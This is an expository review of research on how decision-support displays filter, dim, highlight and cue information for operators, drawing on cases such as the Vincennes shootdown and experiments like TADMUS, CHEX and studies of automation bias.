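Designers can overlook a cue because no instrument shows it directly. Klein describes three airline crews who faced a simulated fuel leak. Each flight engineer found the leak by comparing the levels in different tanks. None could accurately estimate how fast the fuel was leaking, and none noticed when the leak stopped, so the pilots kept taking precautions they no longer needed. The gauges showed fuel levels, but the crews needed the rate of loss and any change in it. A designer could miss this need by checking only that the panel showed fuel data.

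Experienced people also use cues that designers don't list as data. Leon Segal, a former helicopter pilot, pointed out that a navigator could once tell what the pilot was doing by watching which dials he looked at and which switches he touched. New cockpits put many functions on the same screens and buttons, which generally helped the pilot but left the navigator to guess what he was doing. This is a reason to watch people work before simplifying their displays and controls.

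Experienced people also use the absence of an event as evidence. While the F-4s kept circling and didn't swerve, the commander had a reason to go on believing that they hadn't fired. Klein found a display that made such evidence almost impossible to use, in a company's system for automatically telephoning a response team in an environmental emergency. One screen listed the categories of team members, another listed the people in each category, and a third showed who had called back. The officer on watch needed to know who had not called back, so that he could find a replacement. He had to memorise names from one screen and look for them on another, amid noise and interruptions.

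Suppose a system calls 60 people and 52 answer. The operator needs the names of the eight who did not, but a screen that lists only replies will omit them, however well it highlights the replies. To show the missing names, the software must keep a list of everyone expected to reply and remove those who have.

Filtering also makes the absence of an item unreliable as evidence, because operators can't tell a hidden item from an absent one. On an unfiltered display, an officer who sees no second aircraft behind Track 23 may conclude that it is alone. On the *Filter*, the ship whose computer hides thirty of its forty tracks, she can't conclude this, because the software may have hidden the second aircraft.

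The information that matters also changes as people's explanation of the situation changes. Once the cruiser's crew knew that the two aircraft were Iranian F-4s, the identification signal added nothing new, and the commander could ignore it while he watched range, speed and radar use. Software might reasonably dim the signal then, but the signal would be the first thing to check if somebody began to doubt the identification. Software that hides whatever is irrelevant under the current explanation will tend to hide the data that could show the explanation is wrong.

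### What Klein wrote about filtering

In his 1993 report, Klein says that decision makers don't use systems based on "screening and filtering," by which he means narrowing down possible actions. His remark is not evidence against filtering data.

Klein also discusses reminders. Extra information on the display might make up for an operator's inexperience, but it adds clutter and irritates people who don't need it. One remedy is an interface that senses the operator's skill and needs and shows the information only when it is appropriate. Klein wrote that such interfaces had not yet been successful, and that expert systems couldn't reliably tell what the operator was thinking. He was judging the software of 1993, so his conclusion may not hold for later systems.

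In the 1997 report, Klein notes that experienced commanders often tell their subordinates not to filter any data, because the commanders can see patterns that the subordinates miss. But he adds that this produces an information explosion, and that skilled decision makers don't need to see all the data. They need to be able to get to the data that would be informative, given what they currently believe.

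Klein also cites research on the effects of too much information. In one study, expert meteorologists agreed substantially less about microbursts (sudden, violent downdraughts) as they received more and better information. In another, more information did not make forecasts more accurate. These findings are evidence against showing operators everything, but they don't establish that software should choose what to leave out. Klein would rather have the expert choose.

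Studies suggest that experts search for information actively. In one study, the most skilled weather forecasters sometimes plotted data by hand because the computer's plots were too coarse to show some local features. They preferred to start a shift by going over the last several hours of data and forming their own picture, rather than with a briefing or a computer-generated report. Veteran air controllers, who had once marked radar targets with grease pencils, told another research team that they had a better feel for the situation then than later, when computers entered and tagged the aircraft for them.

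The grease pencil example is weaker evidence than the forecaster example, because people may remember their old tools fondly and a better feel for the situation doesn't guarantee better control of aircraft. Klein bases his conclusion that information technology could make decisions worse on observations like these. He doesn't report a trial comparing experts who used a filtered display with experts who used an unfiltered one.

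If he is right, though, an expert who is given a summary, even an accurate one, loses the searching through which she would have formed her own picture. A system could reduce that loss by letting her look at the data behind the summary, change the period it covers and ask for data the designer didn't expect her to want, though she would still need time to do so.

### When experts are a poor guide

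Most of this evidence comes from people recalling their own decisions. People forget details, and Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers can't expect decision makers to explain accurately why they decided as they did, so interviewers have to infer the process from what people report seeing and doing. The interviews also tend to cover memorable incidents, and researchers usually rely on a person's colleagues to say whether that person is an expert.

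The same weakness affects the evidence on mistakes. Klein reports that firefighters, pilots and nurses admitted 25 wrong choices among about 450 decision points, and that lack of experience explained 21 of them. That count would not include cases where an expert followed a misleading cue and never found out.

A test that doesn't depend on memory supports one part of the model. Klein and colleagues gave four chess positions to 16 players and recorded the first move each player mentioned in each. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) worth playing, but 41 of the 64 first moves (64%) were among those 20. Experience can make the first idea a good one, at least in a game where all the information is on the board.

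Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, discussed at length when an expert's intuition can be trusted. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which means that things people can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

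The nurses met both conditions, since sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon learned which babies were ill. A trader who picks individual shares does not meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician believed that he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients himself.

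People's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to whether those intuitions are good. Skill also varies between tasks within one job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud.

This probably applies to the air-defence officer. If she meets 5,000 harmless aircraft for every hostile one, she gets a lot of practice at recognising normal traffic and very little at recognising an attack. A designer should take her seriously when she says Track 23 is odd, but give less weight to her view of what the pilot intends, however sure she sounds, unless exercises have given her the practice she doesn't get on ordinary patrols.

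In some tasks, software should weigh the information. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the experts did better in only 8. Formulas do better where cues are weak, because they pick up slight regularities and apply them consistently. Interviewing experts would be a bad way to choose the cues for such a task.

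Formulas also need certain conditions to work well. The designer must know which variables to include, have many similar past cases and expect that the world won't change much. Hostile aircraft are rare and their pilots can change tactics, so a threat score may not meet these conditions any better than the officer meets hers.

### Cockpits that call for analysis

Kathleen Mosier, who studies automation in aviation, argues that recognition is no longer enough in a modern cockpit. An experienced pilot looking out of the window can recognise when it "looks right" to start descending. On instruments, the same pilot has to work out whether several precise numbers are consistent with one another and with the automation's current mode. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) calls this consistency "coherence" and accuracy about the outside world "correspondence". Pilots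 flying in cloud can often achieve correspondence only through coherence.

Her example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Investigators believe that the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different mode, in which the setting "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At 145 knots, for example, a 3.3-degree descent would lose about 850 feet per minute. The aircraft descended nearly four times as fast and hit a mountain several miles short of the airport.

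The setting was precise and looked much like the one the pilots wanted. More experience recognising normal approaches might even have made them more likely to accept it. The number and the mode did not match, and to find the error the pilots had to stop and check one against the other.

In *Myths of 'Naturalistic' Decision Making in Aviation*, Mosier (2007) calls it a myth that "intuitive" displays can remove the need for analysis, because a simple picture may conceal complicated software with several modes. She wants decision aids to prompt pilots to check how they are deciding, especially when they switch between kinds of task, such as from a visual approach to an instrument approach.

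Mosier argues from accidents and from the nature of the task, and doesn't test a display of her own in either paper. Her objection is compatible with much of Klein's work. He too wanted operators to be able to compare trends and notice discrepancies, and the F-4 commander reached his decision by checking whether a story was coherent. But her objection does rule out asking pilots what they look at on a normal approach and removing everything else from the display. Pilots who rarely look at the mode indicator might not miss it until a change of mode gave the number beside it a different meaning.

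## Does a display built around expert reasoning improve decisions?

In the 1990s the US Navy tried to build a display around the way experienced officers reason. The programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), began with interviews and went on to experiments, so it shows how much a designer can gain from understanding experts.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program because of the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, during a clash with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser's crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 and fired on it, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran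 Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the Navy's new display and its main test. It wrongly gives the year of the shooting as 1986; the date used here comes from the official inquiry, Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

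Klein blamed the display for the crew's false belief that the airliner was descending. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, add that five people at separate displays all reported a descent, while the ship's data tapes recorded a climb. The displays didn't show past altitudes, so anyone who wanted a trend had to remember an earlier number and subtract. It seems likelier that one report influenced the others than that all five people got the subtraction wrong by chance. A better altitude display would only partly protect a crew against such influence.

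### How officers decide and where they slip

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, used the critical decision method to interview 31 people who had worked with Aegis, the air-defence system on ships like the Vincennes. They collected accounts of 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions, 103 of them about what was going on.

Morrison and colleagues report from this analysis that 87% of the information transactions in situation assessment were feature matching, in which officers compared events with ones they had met before. Another 12% were story building, in which they worked out a new explanation for what they saw. Officers chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that applied under the rules of engagement. Hutchins and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same interviews (87% and 13% of assessments, 95% of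 actions), but both sets fit the recognition-primed model.

The percentages measure how often officers used each strategy, not how much depended on it. Story building accounts for only about a dozen of the 103 assessments, but the commander facing the F-4s used it when he decided to hold his fire, and Klein thinks the captain of the Vincennes probably used it when he decided to shoot. A designer who allocated screen space by these percentages would have given very little to the hardest cases.

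The other 80 decisions were about what to do, and only 20 of them were meant to settle the incident. Officers made 24 to get into a better tactical position, 22 to manage resources and 14 to obtain more information. A crew dealing with several aircraft must therefore keep track of many small actions, both finished and pending.

To find out where this fails, Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of officers in a simulator with the Navy's existing displays. Each pair consisted of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence on the captain's behalf. The pairs faced four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest among the background traffic. On average, they took half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. In two cases officers fired on Mirage fighters, once without identifying the aircraft and once without warning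 it first.

Many of the errors were failures of memory. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, recalled a climbing aircraft as descending, or misremembered which aircraft they had warned. Some kept their first assessment of a track through the whole scenario, regardless of later information. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the error counts are a poor guide to performance on an ordinary watch, but the errors gave the designers a list of things to fix.

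### A display that keeps the data within reach

Morrison and colleagues decided that the new system should not filter data or process them extensively, and should leave as much decision-making as possible to the officers. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain that officers who had reviewed early versions wanted the raw data before they would decide to fire. They also distinguish a command display, which shows the user what to do, from a status display, which shows the reasons. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the reasons before she can responsibly give the order.

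The track profile plots a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and draws a line through its past positions. The display replays this history whenever the officer selects the track. It also outlines the zones in which the aircraft could hit the ship and in which the ship could hit the aircraft. The line would slope down for Track 23 and would have sloped up for Flight 655, and the officer would not have to remember any numbers to see this.

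Below the profile, the response manager shows the actions that the ship's battle orders prescribe. Each action has a bar on a distance scale, and the bar runs from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would be effective. A pointer marks the aircraft's current distance, and colours distinguish the actions the crew has taken from those still to come.

The basis-for-assessment module supports story building, an idea from research on jurors, who turn the evidence in a trial into a narrative. The module gives the system's verdict on a track (threat, non-threat or unknown) and lists the evidence for and against it and the assumptions required to accept it. The officer can also see how the data fit a different verdict.

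The list of assumptions is the cleverest part. To call an aircraft a threat, an officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon, and seeing that assumption listed, she can send a friendly aircraft to look. The software's judgment that Track 23 is harmless might rest on the assumption that only airliners were leaving the shared airfield that morning. Reading that could remind an officer of the note on the whiteboard, which the software has no record of.

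Such a system arguably does process data extensively, since it ranks tracks by priority, judges whether each is a threat and prompts the crew to act. On the four-stage model, it automates a good deal of the analysis and some of the decision. The designers ruled out removing the data behind these judgements, so an officer could call it up for any track.

In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) describes an early alerts window that listed only the latest alert for each track and put the older ones behind a "History" button. If an officer cancelled the latest alert, the button disappeared too, and the officer could not see the track's earlier alerts until a new one arrived.

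### Eight teams in a simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight expert teams. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks, using the display beside its usual screens in two scenarios and the usual screens alone in the other two. This made 32 runs in total, and the order of scenarios and conditions varied between teams. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the display 66% of the time.

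| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through the scenario | More |
| Critical contacts named late in the scenario | No difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Tracks warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer |
| Talk to clarify speed, altitude, radar emissions or the overall picture | Less |
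| Talk to clarify a track's location or status | No difference |
| Share of talk devoted to critical contacts | Slightly more, but not significantly |

Five independent experts had decided which contacts were critical. Teams without the aid caught up by the end, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. The aid therefore mostly saved time, which matters when a captain may have under four minutes to decide.

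The officers' questions are good evidence that they used the information on the display. They asked fewer questions about information it showed, such as altitude, but just as many about information it didn't, such as whether a track had responded to a warning. General enthusiasm for a new screen would probably have reduced both kinds of question.

The number of warnings stayed the same with the aid, which is harder to explain. Several experts told the researchers that warning an aircraft or illuminating it with radar is provocative, and that a commander with a good picture of the situation may prefer to wait. But if the aid had made commanders more willing to wait, they should have issued fewer warnings.

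The statistics also warrant caution. The test on sensor messages has 15 degrees of freedom, which assumes 16 independent comparisons, but only eight teams took part, so presumably each supplied two. The reported value of 2.16 just passes the usual threshold for 15 degrees of freedom. With one comparison per team, there would be seven degrees of freedom and 2.16 would miss the threshold of about 2.36, though averaging each team's runs might also have changed the value.

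A larger problem is that the cause of the gains is unclear. The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, and they added the aid to the existing screens instead of replacing them. The teams got more display space, graphs in place of numbers, a record of past actions and a design based on expert reasoning all at once, and any of these might explain the results. No one compared the display with a version that filtered tracks, so the experiment can't show that the designers were right not to filter.

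The failure of one module suggests that the theory alone was not enough to produce a useful display. Feature matching was by far the most common strategy, so the designers built a window for it, called comparison to norms, in which coloured squares showed how well a track's readings fitted a typical threat. Officers didn't like the window or use it as intended, and the team dropped it from the next version. Morrison and colleagues credit the popular track profile with supporting feature matching too, but the profile's graph of altitude over time would be useful under almost any theory of how officers think.

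The officers asked for a link between the aid and the map, more tracks on the priority list, and the power to override the system's priorities and threat assessments. They seem to have judged a track by comparing it with the others around it, which is hard to do in a window devoted to a single track.

The experiment didn't measure whether the display would prevent another incident like the Vincennes shootdown. Officers rated the basis-for-assessment module highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but those ratings don't show whether it reduced mistaken attacks. They mostly used the upper half of the display, which held the track summary, profile and response manager. They said the basis for assessment helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but the captain of the Vincennes had very little time. More practice might have made reading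 it quicker. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study the display combined with training.

### Leaving actions off the list

The response manager showed the same long list of actions for every aircraft, including many unsuitable for an airliner. A list tailored to the type of aircraft would be shorter and quicker to read, but officers might overlook the actions it left out. A smaller experiment could compare the two lists.

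St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, showed 16 US Navy officers printed snapshots of eight situations in the Persian Gulf. Five involved assumed commercial aircraft (two airliners and three helicopters) and three involved assumed enemy aircraft, and all eight were behaving somewhat provocatively. Each officer had 15 seconds to give an order, and also rated the threat from 1 to 7. The officers saw every snapshot with three different lists:

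- The full list had all the actions, which experts had taken from ships' battle orders.
- The tailored list had only the first five actions for commercial aircraft, all of them defensive, and only the remaining actions for enemy aircraft.
- The colour-coded list had all the actions, with green and yellow backgrounds for the two groups and a label saying which group suited the aircraft.

St. John told the officers that the lists were only suggestions and that they could order any action, listed or not, or do nothing. He then scored each order from 0 (basic defence and monitoring) to 5 (the most aggressive actions).

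For the assumed commercial aircraft, officers gave milder orders when they saw the tailored list. They could have ordered stronger actions from memory, and they did choose stronger actions when these were on the list. Their threat ratings hardly changed, so the list could change what an officer ordered without changing how dangerous the officer judged the aircraft to be.

St. John concludes that the list worked as a memory aid, directing officers' attention to certain actions, and did not change how they understood the situation. He had watched them go down the list, sometimes with a forefinger, deciding on each action in turn. All the officers remembered the snapshots from one list to the next, so they may have repeated their earlier threat ratings to be consistent, which would hide a small effect. However, remembering the snapshots didn't stop them from changing their orders.

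The lists made no significant difference for the enemy aircraft. This is weak evidence that they had no effect, because there were only three such snapshots and an earlier experiment by St. John and a colleague had found an effect for both kinds of aircraft.

St. John reports that the lists influenced the eight officers who had served as commanding officers or tactical action officers as much as the other eight. The statistic he prints compares the two groups' average scores, not how much the lists influenced each group. But the earlier experiment also found that experience did not reduce the lists' influence, and a serving tactical action officer on a modern destroyer showed a strong effect. These results fit poorly with the simplest form of the recognition-primed model, since a list on the screen should make little difference to an expert who retrieves an action from memory.

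Officers gave similar orders with the colour-coded list and the full list, even though the colour-coded list classified the aircraft exactly as the tailored list did and marked the same actions as suitable. Leaving actions off the list therefore affected orders more than recommending actions did. Of the ten officers whom St. John asked, seven preferred the colour-coded list for standing watch, three preferred the full list, and none chose the tailored list.

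The tailored list filters out possible actions rather than facts about the aircraft. Whether it made the orders worse depends on what the aircraft were, and St. John didn't score any order as right or wrong. If an aircraft is an airliner, a milder order may be better. St. John argues that the tailored list must have constrained officers, because those who could see every action chose differently. That is a fair argument about who controls the decision, but officers' own preferences are not always safer, as Flight 655 showed.

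The colours had no proven benefit either. St. John thought they might make officers faster or more careful, but left that for later research. He also suggested using the lists' influence deliberately by adding entries such as "consider alternative explanations for aircraft behavior". An officer working down the list would then see a prompt to think again before reaching the more aggressive actions.

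### Rebuilding the threat assessment

Experienced officers told the designers of the basis-for-assessment module that its method of rating and ranking threats was too simple. Liebhaber and Feher describe the follow-up studies that produced the threat score and the display with supporting and opposing bars.

Officers in these studies typically used 6 to 13 of 18 possible cues, and which ones they used depended on what they thought the aircraft was, such as an airliner or a military jet. When a reading didn't fit, they did not change their minds about the type of aircraft, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for the reading. One conflicting reading on an important cue could still change the threat rating, but the overall pattern of readings seemed to have little influence.

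The researchers then wrote an algorithm that works in much the same way. It checks the six most important cues, and checks the others only if one of the six is outside the range expected for the presumed type of aircraft. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, so the two sets of ratings shared about half their variation. The reported significance level of 0.022 implies that the correlation was calculated from only about ten data points.

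The researchers compared the algorithm with officers' ratings, not with what the aircraft turned out to be. If officers hold on to their first idea of an aircraft for too long, an algorithm that imitates them closely may do the same. If a hostile pilot kept all six main cues looking normal, the algorithm would also leave the remaining cues unprocessed. Officers will find such an algorithm easy to follow because it uses the same cues they do, but that also makes it a poor check on their mistakes.

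The proposed display partly makes up for this because it lists every cue, including those the algorithm may not have needed. Officers also asked for a history of the threat rating, and for the words high, medium and low instead of numbers, because they thought numbers implied more precision than the ratings had. Liebhaber and Feher based the design on interviews and earlier studies, and had not yet tested whether officers make better decisions with it. A later experiment tried something similar to the design's fainter type on the aircraft symbols.

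## Does it help to highlight what matters or dim what does not?

In the later experiment, reported in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced US Navy users watched a crowded airspace in a simulated air-defence task and took defensive action against significant threats. An algorithm continuously rated every aircraft on the map and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

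Users responded to threatening aircraft 25% faster with dimming than with an ordinary display. That would cut a 40-second response to 30 seconds, and a jet at 500 knots covers about 1.4 nautical miles in those ten seconds. Dimming helped most with threats closer to the edges of the display, and 25 of the 27 users preferred it.

The users spot-checked the ratings, and they judged almost the same aircraft to be significant threats with dimming as without it. In a conference paper on the same experiment, St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) add that dimming increased the attention users paid to threats. Dimming therefore seems to have changed what users looked at first without changing their conclusions.

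St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, say the algorithm used "relatively simple rules" to rate aircraft. Bela Feher, who worked on the experiment, also helped develop the threat score in the Track 23 example, so the dimming rules may have worked similarly. Rules like these would probably dim Track 23 because of its civilian reply and low score, even if it were hostile.

The evidence on how users handled wrong ratings is indirect. If they had simply accepted wrong ratings, dimming should have changed which aircraft they judged threatening, but those judgments hardly changed. However, the 25% is an average, so it could combine much faster responses to threats that stayed bright with slower responses to a few the algorithm wrongly dimmed.

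### Dimming, shrinking and removing

To reduce clutter, a designer must choose what to do with low-rated symbols and which ratings count as low. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes a Navy experiment that compared two decluttered displays with a standard one, and a medium cut-off with a high one. Suppose a medium cut-off leaves 15 of the 40 aircraft bright and a high one leaves five. The officer can search five much faster, but the high cut-off is more likely to dim a real threat.

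Dimming keeps a symbol's shape and label but makes both harder to read. Shrinking the symbol to a dot keeps only its position and movement. The officer could still see that one dot had drifted out of a stream of airliners, but she would have to select it to learn what it was. Shrinking is probably better when labels overlap, since a faint label still covers whatever is underneath. Removing the symbol raises harder questions, because the display would no longer show her that there is an aircraft to ask about.

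St. John and Smallman report a test of something close to removal, in which users supervised a mission while messages arrived from their team. One tool wrote every message on the map and left it there. A second put new messages on the map and hid older ones until the user asked for them. A third showed nothing on the map until the user asked. The second tool worked best. It hid messages by age, which is certain and easy for the user to understand. Hiding aircraft by threat depends on an estimate, so this result only weakly supports it.

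### Listing the changes an operator missed

Dimming reflects only the current state of the map, but an officer who has spent a minute on the radio also needs to know what changed while she wasn't looking. People are bad at working this out. In Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, undergraduates watched a simplified air-defence display for threatening changes in course, speed or radar use, with breaks to do mental arithmetic. Those with only the usual display correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task.

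St. John and Smallman report that in a related experiment people missed 30% of significant changes even while watching the screen, and up to 48% after interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds.

Smallman and St. John's remedy is a table called CHEX (Change History Explicit). Software detects each significant change and adds a row with the time, the aircraft and what it did. The user can sort the rows, and selecting one highlights the aircraft on the map. If Track 23 turned toward the ship during the radio call, the officer would find the turn listed in the table.

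The first experiment compared CHEX with a plain table not linked to the map, and with the same table plus a red circle around each changed aircraft. The plain table helped, but adding the circles did not help further. People took 29% longer to find critical changes with the circles than with CHEX. The circles cluttered the map, and because they all looked alike, they didn't show which change was urgent or which came first.

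A second experiment tested instant replay, which ran the missed period at twenty times normal speed.

| Display | Significant changes detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary map | 60% |
| Replay | 60% |
| Replay with changes marked | Nearly 80% |
| CHEX | 100% |

Plain replay was no better than having no tool, because people still had to spot the changes for themselves.

Smallman and St. John studied how to present significant changes and set aside how software should detect them, so the 100% result shows only that people can use a good list. If the software failed to log Track 23's turn, an officer who had learned to rely on the table might be less likely to notice the turn than one who had never had a table.

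### What a wrong highlight costs

The same problem affects highlighting, and a simple calculation shows how large it can be. Call a highlight valid if the item the person needs is among those highlighted. Suppose that finding an aircraft takes 8 seconds with no aid, 3 seconds with a valid highlight and 12 seconds when the highlight is on the wrong aircraft. If a share *v* of highlights is valid, the mean time is

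3*v* + 12(1 − *v*).

At 90% validity, the mean time is 3.9 seconds, less than half the unaided time of 8 seconds. Highlighting reduces the mean time whenever validity is above 4/9, or about 44%, so by this measure even a rather poor highlight helps.

But the mean is often the wrong measure. In the 10% of cases where the highlight is wrong, the search takes 50% longer than with no aid. If the officer has ten seconds to act, she always succeeds unaided but fails one time in ten with the highlight. Validity may also be lower in the cases that matter most. Suppose the highlight is valid 90% of the time overall but only 30% of the time for hostile aircraft, because they are rare and their pilots try to look harmless. She would then take 9.3 seconds on average to find one, which is slower than with no highlight.

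Fisher and Tan, who studied what they called the highlighting paradox in 1989, pointed to another factor besides validity: how often people look at the highlighted items first. In the example, an officer who ignored the highlight half the time would average about 6 seconds instead of 3.9. She would lose half the benefit but be exposed to only half of the wrong highlights.

A standard model of visual search helps to explain where the 12 seconds come from. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, gives it as

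search time = *a* + *tN*/2,

where *a* is the time needed to confirm a find and respond, *t* is the time needed to inspect and reject one item, and *N* is the number of items. The division by two is there because people find the target, on average, after checking half of the items. With *a* at 2 seconds, *t* at 0.3 seconds and forty aircraft, the search takes 8 seconds.

Now suppose the software circles six of the forty aircraft. If the target is one of them, the officer finds it in about 2.9 seconds. If it isn't, she spends 1.8 seconds rejecting all six and then searches the other 34, for a total of 8.9 seconds. A wrong highlight delays her by only 0.9 seconds if she moves on promptly. The break-even validity falls to 15%, which software would achieve by choosing six aircraft at random.

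The other three seconds in the first example would have to come from rechecking the ringed aircraft or from reluctance to believe that the ring was wrong. The time lost to a wrong highlight therefore depends heavily on how long people persist with it. A designer can measure this by including some wrong highlights in the test and timing those cases separately. The calculation also assumes that the officer eventually finds the right aircraft, but she may accept the wrong one or never look for a second threat.

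### Cues for one target and misses elsewhere

Warden, Wickens and colleagues measured the benefit of cues that were always correct in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (2022). Participants sat in a room with 32 objects made of toy blocks and looked for a target object through a headset that adds images to the view. In some trials the headset showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target marked, or a picture of the target.

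| Cue | Mean search time |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 seconds |
| Picture of the target | 9.2 seconds |
| Small map | 6.7 seconds |
| Arrow | 4.9 seconds |

The arrow halved search time, and errors fell from 18.8% to 7.3%, though the evidence on errors is weaker because each person did only eight trials with each cue. Showing people where to look helped much more than reminding them what to look for. Warden and colleagues suspect that some participants followed the arrow or the map without checking that the object was the right one, which would not have hurt their performance because the cues were always correct.

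Earlier research for the military looked at how cues affect what people notice in the rest of the scene. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) examined helmet-mounted displays for the US Army. In *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001) had people look for targets hidden in terrain and varied cue precision and the amount of clutter. Warden and colleagues summarise the series as showing that cues on a head-mounted display worked better than similar cues lower down, but that the overlaid images had a smaller drawback of making people worse at detecting small targets that had no cue.

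That drawback could have two causes. The image may obscure or clutter the scene behind it, which a thinner arrow should reduce. Or the cue may hold people's attention so that they search the rest of the scene less carefully, an effect called attentional tunnelling that a thinner arrow would do little to prevent.

Warden (2024) tested for tunnelling in three experiments, on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target and for a less expected but more important one. The software sometimes cued the routine target but never the important one. Cues for the routine target made searches much faster in all three experiments. When the software cued the wrong object, people made many more errors, often by following the cue.

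In each of the three experiments, people missed the important target more often when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not statistically significant even when the three were combined (*p* = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval runs from one percentage point fewer misses to ten points more. The data are compatible both with no tunnelling and with an effect that would matter a great deal on a warship. The important target appeared in only a few trials, which is realistic but makes the cue's effect on misses hard to measure.

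Warden also found that two cues, one for the general direction and one for the exact location, worked better than one. When the software was wrong, though, the pair led to slightly more errors than a single cue, which suggests that a more helpful cue can also be harder to ignore.

### Cues that appear only when someone has missed a change

A display can limit clutter by showing a cue only to people who need it. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) did this with an eye tracker in *Eyes on the Mission*. Twenty-five participants, mostly students in military training programmes, commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy with three drones. When a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a missile's range, the display added a message, a change of colour or a blinking box only if the participant had not looked at the relevant area within three seconds.

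Each participant did one session with the cues and one without. Half of the 100-point score depended on the convoy's remaining health, and the rest on speed and on reports of late air strikes. Average scores were higher with the cues, but the improvement was significant only for people who did the session without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both sessions.

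Jei and colleagues raise the possibility that the cues help only people with some practice. But the same pattern could also arise if the cues helped everyone and practice improved scores in the second session. Suppose that practice adds *L* points to the second session and the cues add *D* points whenever they appear. People who get the cues second score *D* + *L* points higher with them than without them. For people who get the cues first, the difference is *D* − *L*, which is close to zero if *D* and *L* are about equal. A larger experiment that compared only first sessions would help to separate the two explanations.

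Puzzlingly, Jei and colleagues also report that 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues. They take this to mean that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used them unconsciously. Participants may also have seen the messages and taken them for an ordinary part of the display. The cues did not significantly shorten the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption, when a reminder of missed changes ought to help.

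What an aid marks may matter more than how many things it marks. Jei and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues with two aids for interpreting military scenes. One aid marked every person and vehicle, while the other marked only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential items better with the second aid, although it marked fewer items overall. But the second aid marked useful things that the first did not, so the experiment doesn't show that marking fewer items helps by itself.

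### A monitor that missed six events

A cue can also be a message that announces an event, and the operator may come to assume that no message means nothing has happened. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA gives the details.

Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

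There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 not announced | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is the column's total minus its other two figures.) For the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any response as correct, since even pressing a wrong button showed that the person had noticed. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for people without it.

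Over all 100 events, people did better with the aid than without it, but they did worse with it on the twelve where it failed. The published abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. Both accounts fit the twelve failures but not the overall result.

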